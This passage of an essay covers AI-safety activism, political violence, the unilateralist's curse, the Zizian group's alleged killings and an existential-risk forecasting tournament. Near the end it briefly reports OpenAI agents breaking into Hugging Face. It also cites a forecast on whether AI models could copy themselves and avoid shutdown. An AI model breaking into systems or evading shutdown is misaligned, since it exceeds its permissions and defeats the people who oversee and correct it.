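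A rule that allowed violence to anyone sufficiently sure of a catastrophe would be available to every group that felt sure. In 1994 Paul Hill murdered a doctor and his escort outside an abortion clinic in Florida, and argued that he was defending unborn children. Somebody who thinks that each day's delay in building superintelligence costs 170,000 lives, to use Bostrom's figure, could turn the same rule against PauseAI. (A person who accepts side constraints, as Nozick did, can reject most such violence without any of these calculations.)

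Yudkowsky, whose warnings Weiss-Blatt blames for driving people to extremes, has long argued against this kind of reasoning. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), he wrote that people evolved to believe sincerely that seizing power for themselves is good for the tribe. So when someone concludes that a terrible act would serve the greater good, they have most likely made a mistake in their thinking.

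In a 2023 essay in *Time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international ban on training powerful AI and said that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. Critics often quote the essay against him. He has replied that he was describing how governments would enforce a treaty, and that attacks by individuals would not stop AI. Government enforcement does differ from individual attacks, because governments would announce the rule in advance, apply it to everybody and have the power to make it work. Someone can accept this distinction and still think his proposal is dangerously likely to start a war.

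Other advocates condemned the attack just as clearly in April 2026. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), PauseAI's largest funder, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, said it was "the opposite of everything we stand for" in a CNN report carried by KRDO.

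### What radical tactics do to a cause

Researchers have tested whether extreme tactics discredit a cause, though mostly with movements other than AI safety. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff ran six experiments for *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), in which people read about protests by animal rights, anti-Trump, anti-abortion and other activists. Participants supported a movement less when its members blocked roads or damaged property than when they protested mildly. In five of the six experiments, the extreme tactics also reduced support for the cause itself.

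Evidence from real events points the same way. Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza (2019) used a survey that was already under way in Spain when riots broke out in Barcelona. Support for 15-M, the protest movement that people associated with the rioters, fell by 12 percentage points on average. Omar Wasow, in *Agenda Seeding* (2020), studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Non-violent protests raised the Democratic share of the presidential vote in nearby counties by 1.6 to 2.5 per cent. Violent protests moved white voters towards the Republicans in 1968 by an estimated 1.5 to 7.9 per cent.

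A radical group may still help moderate groups in the same movement. Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested this in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), using two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. In each, everyone read the same description of a moderate group, but the tactics and aims of a second group in the movement varied. When the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, participants saw the moderate group as less radical, identified with it more and supported it more. Radical aims did not have this effect.

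Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect outside the laboratory by surveying 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to support Friends of the Earth more. The 2.6-point rise is small, and since the study had no comparison group, something else could have caused it.

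These results are compatible because the first group of studies measured support for the movement or cause that used the tactics, while the second measured support for another group. Stop AI's blockades could therefore reduce support for Stop AI and help PauseAI. But participants in the experiments knew which group had done what. PauseAI and Stop AI have similar names, some of the same former members and the same fear. Commentators called Moreno-Gama a "PauseAI activist" within days of his arrest, and Krishnan blamed "the doomers" in general. If the public sees only one movement, PauseAI shares the blame instead of benefiting from the contrast. That gives PauseAI a practical reason, besides its principles, to keep its distance from people who break the law.

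### The unilateralist's curse

PauseAI can't stop them by keeping its distance. Elmore could expel the founders of Stop AI, but they didn't need her permission to chain a door. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When any one of several well-meaning people can act alone, the person who most overestimates the value of acting is the most likely to do it.

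Suppose an act's true value is −1, so it does harm. Each person estimates the value with a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and acts if their estimate is above zero. One person makes an error that large with probability *p* = 16 per cent. If *n* people judge independently, the chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| People who could act | Chance that somebody does |
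|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

Nobody in this example is reckless or selfish, and each person is right 84 per cent of the time. In a large movement the same thing can happen with acts that almost everyone sees are terrible. If the true value is −3, a single person goes wrong about once in 740 times, but among a thousand people the chance that somebody does is 74 per cent. One violent act by a supporter therefore says little about what the other 999 think. (It may also have nothing to do with estimates, as when the person is psychotic.)

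Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg proposed several remedies. One is to share information and reasons before anyone acts. If the five people average their estimates and act only when the average is above zero, the chance of a mistake drops from 58 per cent to about 1 per cent. Another is to follow the group's decision. A majority vote among the five would be wrong about 3 per cent of the time.

People who can't consult one another can still allow for the curse, as a sensible bidder does at an auction. The highest bidder has probably overestimated what the lot is worth, so everyone should bid a little less than their estimate. Similarly, someone about to act alone should ask why the others who could have acted have not. If each of the five acts only on an estimate above 0.83, the chance that anyone does the harmful thing falls back to 16 per cent. This rule would rarely prevent a beneficial act,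 since at least one of the five would still do it 98 per cent of the time if its true value were +1.

The principle is meant for acts whose effects fall on everyone, so it need not silence lone dissenters who are right, such as Rotblat, whose departure from Los Alamos committed nobody else to anything. Reichstadter's fast mainly endangered his own health, so he needed less agreement from other campaigners for it than for a blockade that the public might blame on all of them. Somebody planning violence can't look for agreement, because most of the people they asked would refuse and some would call the police. They have to rely on their own estimate, or on the few people they trust to keep a secret.

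Asking those few people may not help much, because their estimates may not be independent. If five people have read the same essays, talk mainly to one another and take their views from the most confident member, they all make the same error, and the chance that they agree to do something harmful is again 16 per cent.

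## The Zizians: a small activist group linked to killings

The Zizians were a group of roughly ten people who largely cut themselves off from their former friends. Outsiders named them after Ziz LaSota, the blogger whose ideas they followed. LaSota's lawyers say she avoids the name and denies that she and her friends formed a cult. Authorities link the group to six deaths between November 2022 and January 2025. In February 2026, according to Newsday, seven members were in jail in three states awaiting trial, so prosecutors had not yet proved any of the killings in court.

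LaSota came to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2016 to study the dangers of AI and gained a following for her radical ideas about AI, veganism and gender, according to Courthouse News. Two people around her, Leatham and Dao, had also joined the rationalist community. The group split from that community around 2019, according to The Independent. In November 2019, LaSota, Leatham and two others protested in masks outside a retreat held by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which Anna Salamon had helped to found and which runs workshops on how to think more clearly. Sheriff's deputies arrested the four protesters. In August 2022, LaSota's sister and a friend reported that she had fallen from her boat into San Francisco Bay. The Coast Guard searched for 30 hours, but LaSota had faked her death.

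### Six deaths

In November 2022 Curtis Lind, a landlord of about 80 in Vallejo, north of San Francisco, was badly wounded in an attack. He shot two of the alleged attackers, killing Emma Borhanian. Prosecutors charged two of his tenants, Dao and Leatham, over both the attack and Borhanian's death, because California law can hold attackers responsible for a killing that their attack provokes.

On New Year's Eve somebody shot Richard and Rita Zajko dead at their home in Pennsylvania. Their daughter Michelle, an associate of LaSota's, turned 30 that day. Her mother had texted her a few hours earlier to apologise for their rift and got no reply. A neighbour's doorbell camera recorded a car pulling up and a voice shouting "Mom!" Prosecutors did not charge Michelle Zajko until June 2026, and *One of the Zizian Cult Members Has Now Been Charged* (Barmann, 2026) reports that there is still no "smoking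 gun". The district attorney thinks she had help. ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026) quotes him as saying that if she did not pull the trigger, she was "certainly aligned with those who did". She denies it, and has suggested in court filings that her father may have killed her mother and then himself.

Lind survived his wounds and was the main witness against Dao and Leatham. On 17 January 2025 somebody stabbed him to death outside his property. Open Vallejo (2025) reported that prosecutors allege Maximilian Snyder, a 22-year-old data scientist, lay in wait for Lind to stop him from testifying.

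Three days later, border agents stopped a car on a Vermont highway. Prosecutors accuse Teresa Youngblut, then 21, of opening fire and killing one of the agents, David Maland. An agent fired back, wounding Youngblut and killing her companion, Felix Bauckholt, according to CBS News. Her lawyers say there are "reasons to question the accuracy and forthrightness" of the officers' accounts (Keays, 2026, *‘Substantial concerns’*). They also complained in July that after 18 months they had received little of the evidence (Vermont Business Magazine, 2026, *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence*). On 28 September, the court held its first hearing in more than a year (Keays, 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*).

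The journalist Max Read linked the group to "at least six murders", but two of the dead, Borhanian and Bauckholt, were members. Lind shot Borhanian, and a border agent shot Bauckholt.

| Deaths | Who faces charges | Their answer | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emma Borhanian, 2022 | Dao and Leatham | Leatham says she is innocent | Awaiting trial, February 2026 |
| Richard and Rita Zajko, 2022 | Michelle Zajko (murder, burglary, conspiracy) | Denies involvement | Charged, June 2026 |
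| Curtis Lind, 2025 | Maximilian Snyder (capital murder) | Not guilty | Awaiting trial, February 2026 |
| David Maland and Felix Bauckholt, 2025 | Teresa Youngblut (murder of Maland; possible death penalty) | Not guilty | Hearing, September 2026 |

LaSota faces lesser charges. Police arrested her in Maryland in February 2025 with Zajko and Daniel Blank, after a landowner complained about people parked in box trucks on his property. All three face state charges of trespassing and illegal possession of guns and drugs. Zajko is also charged with providing the gun that killed Maland, and LaSota is charged federally with having a gun while a fugitive. The federal judge agreed in 2026 to an evaluation of LaSota's mental competence. That November, Fenton (2026) reported in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* that LaSota would act as her own lawyer, which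 American courts allow only competent defendants to do.

Members allegedly attacked a landlord, a member's parents and a border agent, none of whom was building AI. So unlike the attack on Sam Altman's home, these killings don't look like attempts to prevent extinction. If the group's ideas contributed to them, the ones that mattered were about how to treat other people.

### From refusing blackmail to always escalating

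Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025) is the fullest account of those ideas from inside the community. Brennan, a rationalist, interviewed ten people who had been close to the Zizians or to similar groups. For years before anyone died, the Zizians had argued seriously for an obscure version of decision theory (the study of how to choose rationally) under which people should always escalate when threatened. Brennan thinks they turned violent because they believed this theory.

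The ordinary version starts from a sensible point about blackmail. Suppose a blackmailer knows something that would cost her victim $1 million if it came out, and she wants $1,000 to keep quiet. Publishing it would hurt her too, so she makes the threat only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Once she has made the threat, paying looks cheaper than refusing. But if she can tell that someone would never pay, she doesn't threaten them. Yudkowsky and Soares used a case like this in a 2017 paper to argue that people should follow the policy that would be best for them if others predicted it.

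How good the blackmailer's predictions are matters a great deal. If she is right with probability *a*, someone who would pay expects to lose $1,000 × *a*, and someone who would refuse expects to lose $1,000,000 × (1 − *a*). Refusing is the better policy only if

1,000*a* > 1,000,000(1 − *a*)

which means that *a* has to be above about 99.9 per cent. Against a blackmailer who is right 99 per cent of the time, the person who refuses expects to lose $10,000 and the person who pays expects to lose $990.

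Anyone who turns this into a rule of never yielding to threats leaves out the condition about prediction. Unlike such blackmailers, most people who frighten us don't base their actions on how we will respond. A police officer stops a car, or a witness agrees to testify, for other reasons. A reputation for resisting doesn't deter them, so resisting is harmful and has no benefit.

Escalating goes further than refusing to pay a blackmailer. After a refusal, the blackmailer has to decide whether to carry out the threat, and she may well give up. Escalating starts a fight, and if the other side also has a rule against backing down, the fight goes on until one side can't continue, so a group of ten will lose to a government.

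Brennan writes as if it were settled who did what, but that is for the courts to decide. At least one of the deaths also has a simpler explanation. Prosecutors say that Snyder killed Lind to silence a witness, and many people have killed for that reason without knowing any decision theory.

### Fate and the washing-up

According to Brennan, the Zizians felt that the fate of humanity, or of every sentient creature, depended on the minor details of their lives. An interviewee who knew them said this was empowering, because it justified doing strange things and standing up for themselves, but was also "a great trigger for becoming obsessed with whether you're a bad person".

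Effective altruists also think that small things matter, since money saved on dinner can go to a charity, but they compare how much each thing matters. Under even the strong form of Singer's principle, which demands nearly everything, wasting a dollar is a small mistake and letting a child drown is a terrible one. That sense of proportion disappears when every choice becomes a test of character, because a person can fail such a test over a dirty plate. The interviewee thought this was how a gunfight with the police could come to seem about as remarkable as an argument over who had washed the dishes.

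Many people who worry about AI believe that very few others are working on the problem, so anyone who joins may make a real difference. Believing that very few people are good enough to save the world is different, because it lets people dismiss any critic as not good enough. Brennan found that closed groups tended to reject outsiders in this way, as ignorant or evil. Members of the Zizians and of another group, Leverage Research, felt that they were among the most important people who had ever lived.

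Brennan traces some of this to the Sequences, the essays by Yudkowsky that first drew the rationalist community together. Brennan thinks they imply that readers who learn to think better can solve all their own problems and join a small elite that shapes humanity's future. Yudkowsky has shown little interest in leading a cult, and surrounds himself with people who disagree with him. But some readers came to the community hoping for an authority who would perfect them and give them a part in the plan.

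### Heroic responsibility

Yudkowsky's novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, published online from 2010, gave the community the phrase "heroic responsibility" for a related attitude. Harry tells Hermione that someone with this responsibility is to blame for whatever happens. If she reports a problem to a teacher and the teacher does nothing, the failure is still hers. She can't excuse it by pointing to school rules or saying she tried her best.

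This can be good advice. An engineer who reports a fault in a safety test should check a week later whether anybody has fixed it. But she can do that without believing that no rule should ever stop her. If she believes that nothing excuses failure, she will treat the law, a colleague's refusal and her own exhaustion as obstacles to get around. The unilateralist's curse makes this especially dangerous, because she will see others' inaction as proof that she must act, when it may mean she has misjudged the act.

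The attitude also fits badly with the work itself. Brennan describes saving the world as mostly paperwork and small changes to code. Many people who believe AI may soon kill everyone don't have the skills for even that, and they find it hard to see the point of becoming a nurse or a novelist if humanity is about to die out. So they join any project that seems likely to help. Some are rejected again and again or move from one small grant to another, and the unlucky ones end up in a group like those Brennan studied.

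Yet a grand sense of responsibility helped one of Brennan's interviewees a lot. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he moved into Benton House, the first rationalist group house. On tired mornings he told himself that the "lightcone", the community's word for the entire future of the observable universe, depended on his getting up and learning to program. He now works as a programmer and donates to charities for AI safety and global health. He also said that nobody could live like that forever without burning out.

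### Demons at Leverage Research

Leverage Research tried to build a complete theory of psychology. Its researchers drew charts of how a person's goals and beliefs connected, and practised "belief reporting", which meant firmly intending to tell the truth and then saying what they believed. These methods could do harm on their own. For example, someone briefly irritated with a partner might report not loving them and end the relationship. When the theory turned out to be incomplete, some researchers tried bodywork and other alternative practices, and came to think that mental processes could pass from one person to another through tiny changes of expression.

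They called these processes "demons", at first as a metaphor. Over time many of them came to believe in the occult, and even deciding whose turn it was to get groceries meant working around somebody's beliefs about demons. Leverage eventually split into factions that fought one another with rituals.

Leverage's researchers lived together, which saved money, and mostly dated and socialised with one another. It supplied meals and transport, handled their post and looked after them when the psychological sessions brought on a crisis. Some found themselves helpless when they left. Leverage was reluctant to dismiss anyone, so it moved people between research groups even when they were suffering or hurting others. The groups kept their work secret from each other, so the saner ones couldn't act as a check on the rest.

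Not everyone at Leverage had this experience. Groups with a practical goal, such as the one that developed the cryptocurrency Reserve, stayed fairly normal, while those that spent ten hours at a time on each other's psychology did worst. CFAR also develops psychological techniques, but it tests them mostly on outside volunteers, for about an hour each, and drops any technique that doesn't seem to help. These contrasts are suggestive, but people partly chose their groups, and the more stable ones may have preferred the cryptocurrency group.

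### Beliefs or conditions?

Academics who study abusive groups often treat the beliefs as secondary and blame the harm on threats, lack of sleep, isolation or a manipulative leader. Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted instead that the beliefs were the main cause. Brennan's best evidence for this is that several Zizians turned violent when nobody could coerce them. Snyder, in particular, seems to have had little contact with LaSota apart from reading her blog.

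Snyder's case is weaker evidence than it sounds. Open Vallejo's *Suspects in killings of Vallejo witness, Vermont Border Patrol agent connected* (2025) found that Snyder and Youngblut had applied for a marriage licence the previous November. He therefore knew at least one other alleged member very well, and people can put pressure on each other without a leader. Hopkins reported that Snyder has pleaded not guilty, so nobody can yet treat him as an example of what a blog can make a reader do.

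Lack of sleep may have mattered too. The Zizians believed that half of the brain could sleep while the other half stayed awake, and Brennan thinks their attempts to do this probably made them reason worse. Most members of the troubled groups were also vulnerable because of mental illness, past abuse, unemployment or Bay Area rents. Transgender people, whose families often cut them off, were especially likely to join. People with nowhere else to go find it harder to object or leave. But Blume was vulnerable too, and by Brennan's account the people around him helped him learn real skills and become less depressed.

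Benton House shared the community's ideas about AI and its high stakes but wasn't isolated, and it was good for its members. Leverage was isolated but had no theory of escalation, and its members suffered breakdowns and quarrels. The Zizians had both the isolation and a theory of escalation, and they are the only one of the three groups linked to killings. I take this as modest evidence that isolation lets a group's beliefs drift, and that what the group believes then affects how much damage it does. With only one group of each kind, though, the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

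Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, shows how a leader can exploit followers' belief that the stakes are high. Interviewees accused its leader, Brent Dill, of abuse and manipulation, and one former member said the camp was wonderful when he was away. By Brennan's account, Dill persuaded some followers that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed, so curing him seemed worth any amount of their time and money. This is expected-value reasoning about a benefit that nobody can check, and the person promising the benefit also receives the time and money.

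### How a closed group becomes certain

People reasonably treat agreement as evidence. Suppose I give a strange idea one chance in 100 of being true, and each person I ask is three times as likely to accept it if it is true as if it is false. If four people examine it separately and all accept it, the odds rise from 1:99 to 81:99, a probability of 45 per cent. If all four took it from the same blog, their agreement counts only once and the probability is about 3 per cent. Someone who keeps hearing the idea from four housemates can easily mistake a belief they all took from one source for four independent judgments.

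Dill made the problem worse by choosing who spoke. When a follower objected to something he had done, Dill would ask several others. If three said he was wrong and one agreed with him, he sent the one who agreed to talk to the objector. With the same numbers as before, and assuming that people are also three times as likely to reject a false idea as a true one, all four opinions should have made the objector nine times as confident that Dill was wrong. Hearing only from Dill's supporter made the objector a third as confident.

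Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew both Zizians and people at Leverage, thinks rationalists are exposed to this because they distrust mainstream experts. Some try to work everything out for themselves and fail, while others realise they can't and look for somebody who can. "They do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities," she told Brennan. Someone who trusts neither mainstream experts nor their own judgement has no way to notice that the new authority is wrong.

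### Ten interviews and no comparison group

Brennan's interviewees included former partners and clients. They may have been franker with Brennan than with a stranger, but Brennan may also have judged them more gently. The interviews took place after the groups had become notorious, when it is easy to see signs that nobody noticed at the time. The Zizians have no former members to interview, and Brennan admits that any description of life inside the group is speculative.

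One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, and that outsiders just find their murders more interesting. This is hard to test. Prosecutors blame Zizians for four killings in a little over two years (the Zajkos, Lind and Maland). Americans commit about six killings per 100,000 people a year, so at that rate we would expect about 1.3 in that time if there are 10,000 rationalists, or 0.13 if there are only 1,000. Four is well above either figure, especially for a community of educated programmers. But all four killings are linked to a single group, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than four. Even a definite excess wouldn't show whether the community's ideas made people dangerous or attracted people who already were.

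### What Brennan recommends

Much of Brennan's advice to individuals is about keeping access to other people and other sources of evidence. Brennan advises them to have several groups of friends, including some who aren't rationalists, and to get their work, housing and therapy from different places. Brennan also advises them to spend time on projects that can visibly fail, such as a computer program, and to be wary of any group whose main activity is long, tense conversation about its own members' feelings.

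Brennan also tells readers to trust an argument less the longer and more abstract it is, particularly when it concludes that it is all right to hurt people or that nothing else matters. If people had applied this rule to every argument, they would have dismissed AI risk in 2000, when the case for it was long and abstract, yet Brennan credits rationalists with being among the first to warn of the danger. A person can take a speculative danger seriously enough to study it or give money, and still demand far better evidence before harming anyone because of it.

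For the same reason, Brennan wants the community to talk more about "ethical injunctions", Yudkowsky's 2008 term for rules against doing certain things even when people have a very good argument for doing them. An injunction against murder is useful to someone in a closed group because they can refuse to kill without first winning the argument.

Brennan also wants the community to be more honest with newcomers about their chances of finding work in AI safety, and to stop treating other lives as pointless. That is harder when careers advisers call the situation "all hands on deck", as 80,000 Hours did in July 2026, because people who can't get a job in the field may conclude that they are useless.

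Brennan advises staying in touch with a friend who has joined a group that seems to be going wrong, and having ordinary conversations without attacking the group or making the friend defend it. With the Zizians, there was often little time to do this. Several people told Brennan that the main sign somebody had joined was that they disappeared from the internet for a few months.

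## Testing activists' judgement: a forecasting tournament on extinction risk

People who donate, protest or resign over AI are acting on a forecast, but few of them have tested how good they are at forecasting. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose researchers include the psychologist Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which tested some people with strong views on AI alongside some with none. About half of the 169 participants were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, climate or disease. The rest were superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in Tetlock's earlier contests at predicting things such as who would win a foreign election. The organisers hoped the two groups would come to agree if they argued for long enough.

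### How the tournament worked

Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, described the tournament's four stages to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and then in mixed teams. Finally, each team read what the others had written and could revise its forecasts again. Participants had to explain their forecasts, and together they wrote more than five million words.

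The call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for at least three hours a week and offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. Teammates also voted on who gave the most useful explanations, and the winners received cash prizes.

For questions with answers by 2024 or 2030, the organisers set money aside to reward accuracy under a proper scoring rule. Such a rule gives people the best expected reward for stating what they really believe. The simplest is the Brier score. If I say that an event has probability *p*, my penalty is (1 − *p*)² if it happens and *p*² if it doesn't. If I actually believe the probability is *q*, I expect a penalty of

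q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

The slope of this expression is 2(*p* − *q*), so the penalty is smallest when *p* equals *q*, and exaggerating in either direction increases it.

This doesn't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to collect. Survival would also be only weak evidence about whose forecast was better. Someone who puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent gives humanity a 99.62 per cent chance of surviving, and someone who says 3 per cent gives it a 97 per cent chance. If people are still here in 2100, that will favour the first forecaster by odds of only 1.03 to 1.

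For the distant questions, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would typically say, and they were scored on how close those predictions came. Karger, Monrad and colleagues had tested the method in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) on questions whose answers they could check. People who predicted superforecasters' answers were as accurate as people rewarded for being right, and both groups did better than a control group. But those questions were short-range, so the experiment can't show that the method works for forecasts about 2100.

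### Three per cent or 0.38

The organisers counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, gives these median forecasts of extinction caused by AI:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts also gave a 12 per cent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2.13 per cent. Evan Hubinger's personal estimate for extinction, above 10 per cent within a decade, is more than three times what the AI experts gave for the rest of the century. But even the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent chance of extinction isn't small, because with eight billion people alive it comes to about 30 million expected deaths.

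Both groups put the chance of extinction from asteroids and other natural causes at about 0.004 per cent, so the experts weren't more pessimistic about every risk. For natural causes, forecasters can count past events in the geological record.

Neither group was a fair sample of its profession. According to comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42 per cent of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The same comments say that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. Many of the experts had probably read the same books, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who worried about AI more than most, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Three superforecasters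 told Karger they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were just wrong.

The figures may also depend on how the researchers asked the questions. When FRI put them to several hundred members of the public, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction was 2 per cent. The researchers then showed them the odds of some rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and asked again. The median fell by a factor of 600,000, to one in 30 million. In a later version, several people chose the lowest number available. An FRI employee thought experts and superforecasters would be less easily swayed, but nobody had yet tested this on them when Karger spoke to Rodriguez and Harris.

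### Why hardly anyone moved

The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 fell from 6 per cent at the first stage to 3 per cent by the end, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5 per cent to 0.38 per cent. The experts' median was therefore twelve times the superforecasters' at the first stage and about eight times by the end. Karger put little weight on this narrowing, because the news that summer could have changed the experts' minds as easily as the superforecasters' arguments could.

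Several participants blamed the format. One spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and had forgotten the details by the time teammates commented. Another had never seen anybody change their mind in a comment thread and wanted to set up calls. McCluskey, quoted at length in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, thought the organisers had spread the argument too thinly over 59 questions. He would have concentrated on a few, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters remembered decades of AI hype and took the latest progress for more of the same, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Other discussions stalled over whom to trust, with experts citing the risk estimates in a book by Toby Ord and superforecasters asking why one philosopher's opinion was evidence.

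A follow-up in 2023 removed most of these obstacles, but the participants still disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with differing views on AI and had them look for the reasons they disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. Each participant spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the project, and Karger thought that by the end they understood one another's arguments well.

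They also searched for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might bring them closer. The best one was expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap. One question was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics gave this about a 1 per cent chance, but said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1 to 1 per cent. Their forecast for this question now looks low after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, although the agents did not demonstrate all of those abilities.

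Part of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The worried group put the chance of a disaster from AI over the next thousand years at 40 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 30 per cent. Disasters included extinction, or the loss of half the population along with a large fall in wellbeing. A sceptic of this kind may support much the same precautions as a worried person, but with less urgency.

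Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, gave a less flattering explanation. They argued that people who carefully weighed weak evidence about the future should have learned something from one another, while people who mainly look for confirmation would not, especially on questions where they will never be shown to be wrong. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

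The first of those findings also has an innocent explanation. If the danger comes only from AI far more capable than today's, a worried person has no reason to make unusual forecasts about next year. But that doesn't explain why worried participants misjudged what other people thought.

### What had happened by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts. The largest surprises were in AI, where the questions covered three standard tests and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

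| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On average, the experts had given these outcomes about 2.5 times as much probability as the superforecasters had. Better language models raised all four scores together, so the four results are not independent evidence. They favour the experts by odds much closer to 2.5 to 1 than to the 65 to 1 that multiplying the ratios would give.

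The experts and superforecasters expected faster progress than occurred in making hydrogen with renewable electricity and in removing carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of the educated public. As individuals, though, they did no better than simple formulas that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal.

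FRI also found correlations close to zero between how worried participants were about the risks to humanity and how accurate their forecasts were. However, the comparison was unlikely to show a difference, because people who disagreed about extinction had mostly given similar answers about the next few years.

In both groups, people with high reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted other participants' forecasts, did give lower estimates of the risk. The best fifth of superforecasters by this measure put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at only 0.088 per cent. But the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, as Hadshar points out. They are a small social circle and have spent years discussing forecasts together, so their advantage may only reflect how well they know each other's views.

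Events have since moved further from the 2022 forecasts. In July 2025, every AI model failed the olympiad's sixth problem, usually the hardest. A year later, according to *Hurtling through 2026*, several AI systems scored 42 out of 42. Superforecasters had expected the most expensive AI training run up to 2024 to cost $35 million, but Astral Codex Ten noted in 2023 that a leak already put GPT-4's cost at $63 million.

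*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives 2060 as the superforecasters' median date for advanced AI. The superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance, and the experts 9 per cent, that Nick Bostrom, the judge the organisers had chosen, would say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence existed. That question has more than three years to run, but 1 per cent would be very hard to defend today. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a later survey in which half of the 421 respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Most had signed up through an AI newsletter and posts on X, so they were probably more excited about the subject than the superforecasters.

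### Dates that came and went

Unlike the superforecasters, who underestimated AI progress, early singularitarians expected too much too soon. Around 2001 Yudkowsky guessed that the Singularity Institute's own AI would surpass human beings between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, but the institute never built such an AI. Ray Kurzweil, the best-known popular writer on the singularity, made many detailed forecasts for 2019. Volunteers organised by the researcher Stuart Armstrong graded about a hundred and judged more than half false. Other forecasts cannot be judged yet. Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and Kurzweil predicted the singularity itself for 2045.

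Yudkowsky did better on the olympiad. Early in 2022, he put the chance of an AI winning gold by 2025 at 16 per cent or more, while Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expected smoother progress, put it at 8 per cent. Neither thought it likely, but Yudkowsky's figure was about seven times what superforecasters gave later that year.

Yudkowsky should be judged on all of these forecasts, not just the ones that suit one's argument. Someone who keeps announcing that a thing is close will look prophetic when it comes, so the years in which it didn't come have to count as well. If a person says every year for 25 years that there is a 10 per cent chance of superhuman AI within twelve months, and means it, they should expect only a 7 per cent chance that all 25 years will pass without it.

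### Three ways to be too sure

*The Trouble with Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three errors that people often treat as one. Overestimation is thinking I did better than I did, such as believing I got eight answers right when I got five. Overplacement is wrongly thinking I did better than other people. Overprecision is being too sure that my answer is accurate, and so giving ranges that are too narrow.

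These errors can go in opposite directions. Suppose people usually score five out of ten on a quiz, but this one is so hard that everyone scores two. I can tell it went badly but not how badly, so I guess I got three. I know even less about how the others did, so I guess they got four. I have overestimated my score and still think I am below average. Moore and Healy found this pattern on hard quizzes, and the reverse on easy ones.

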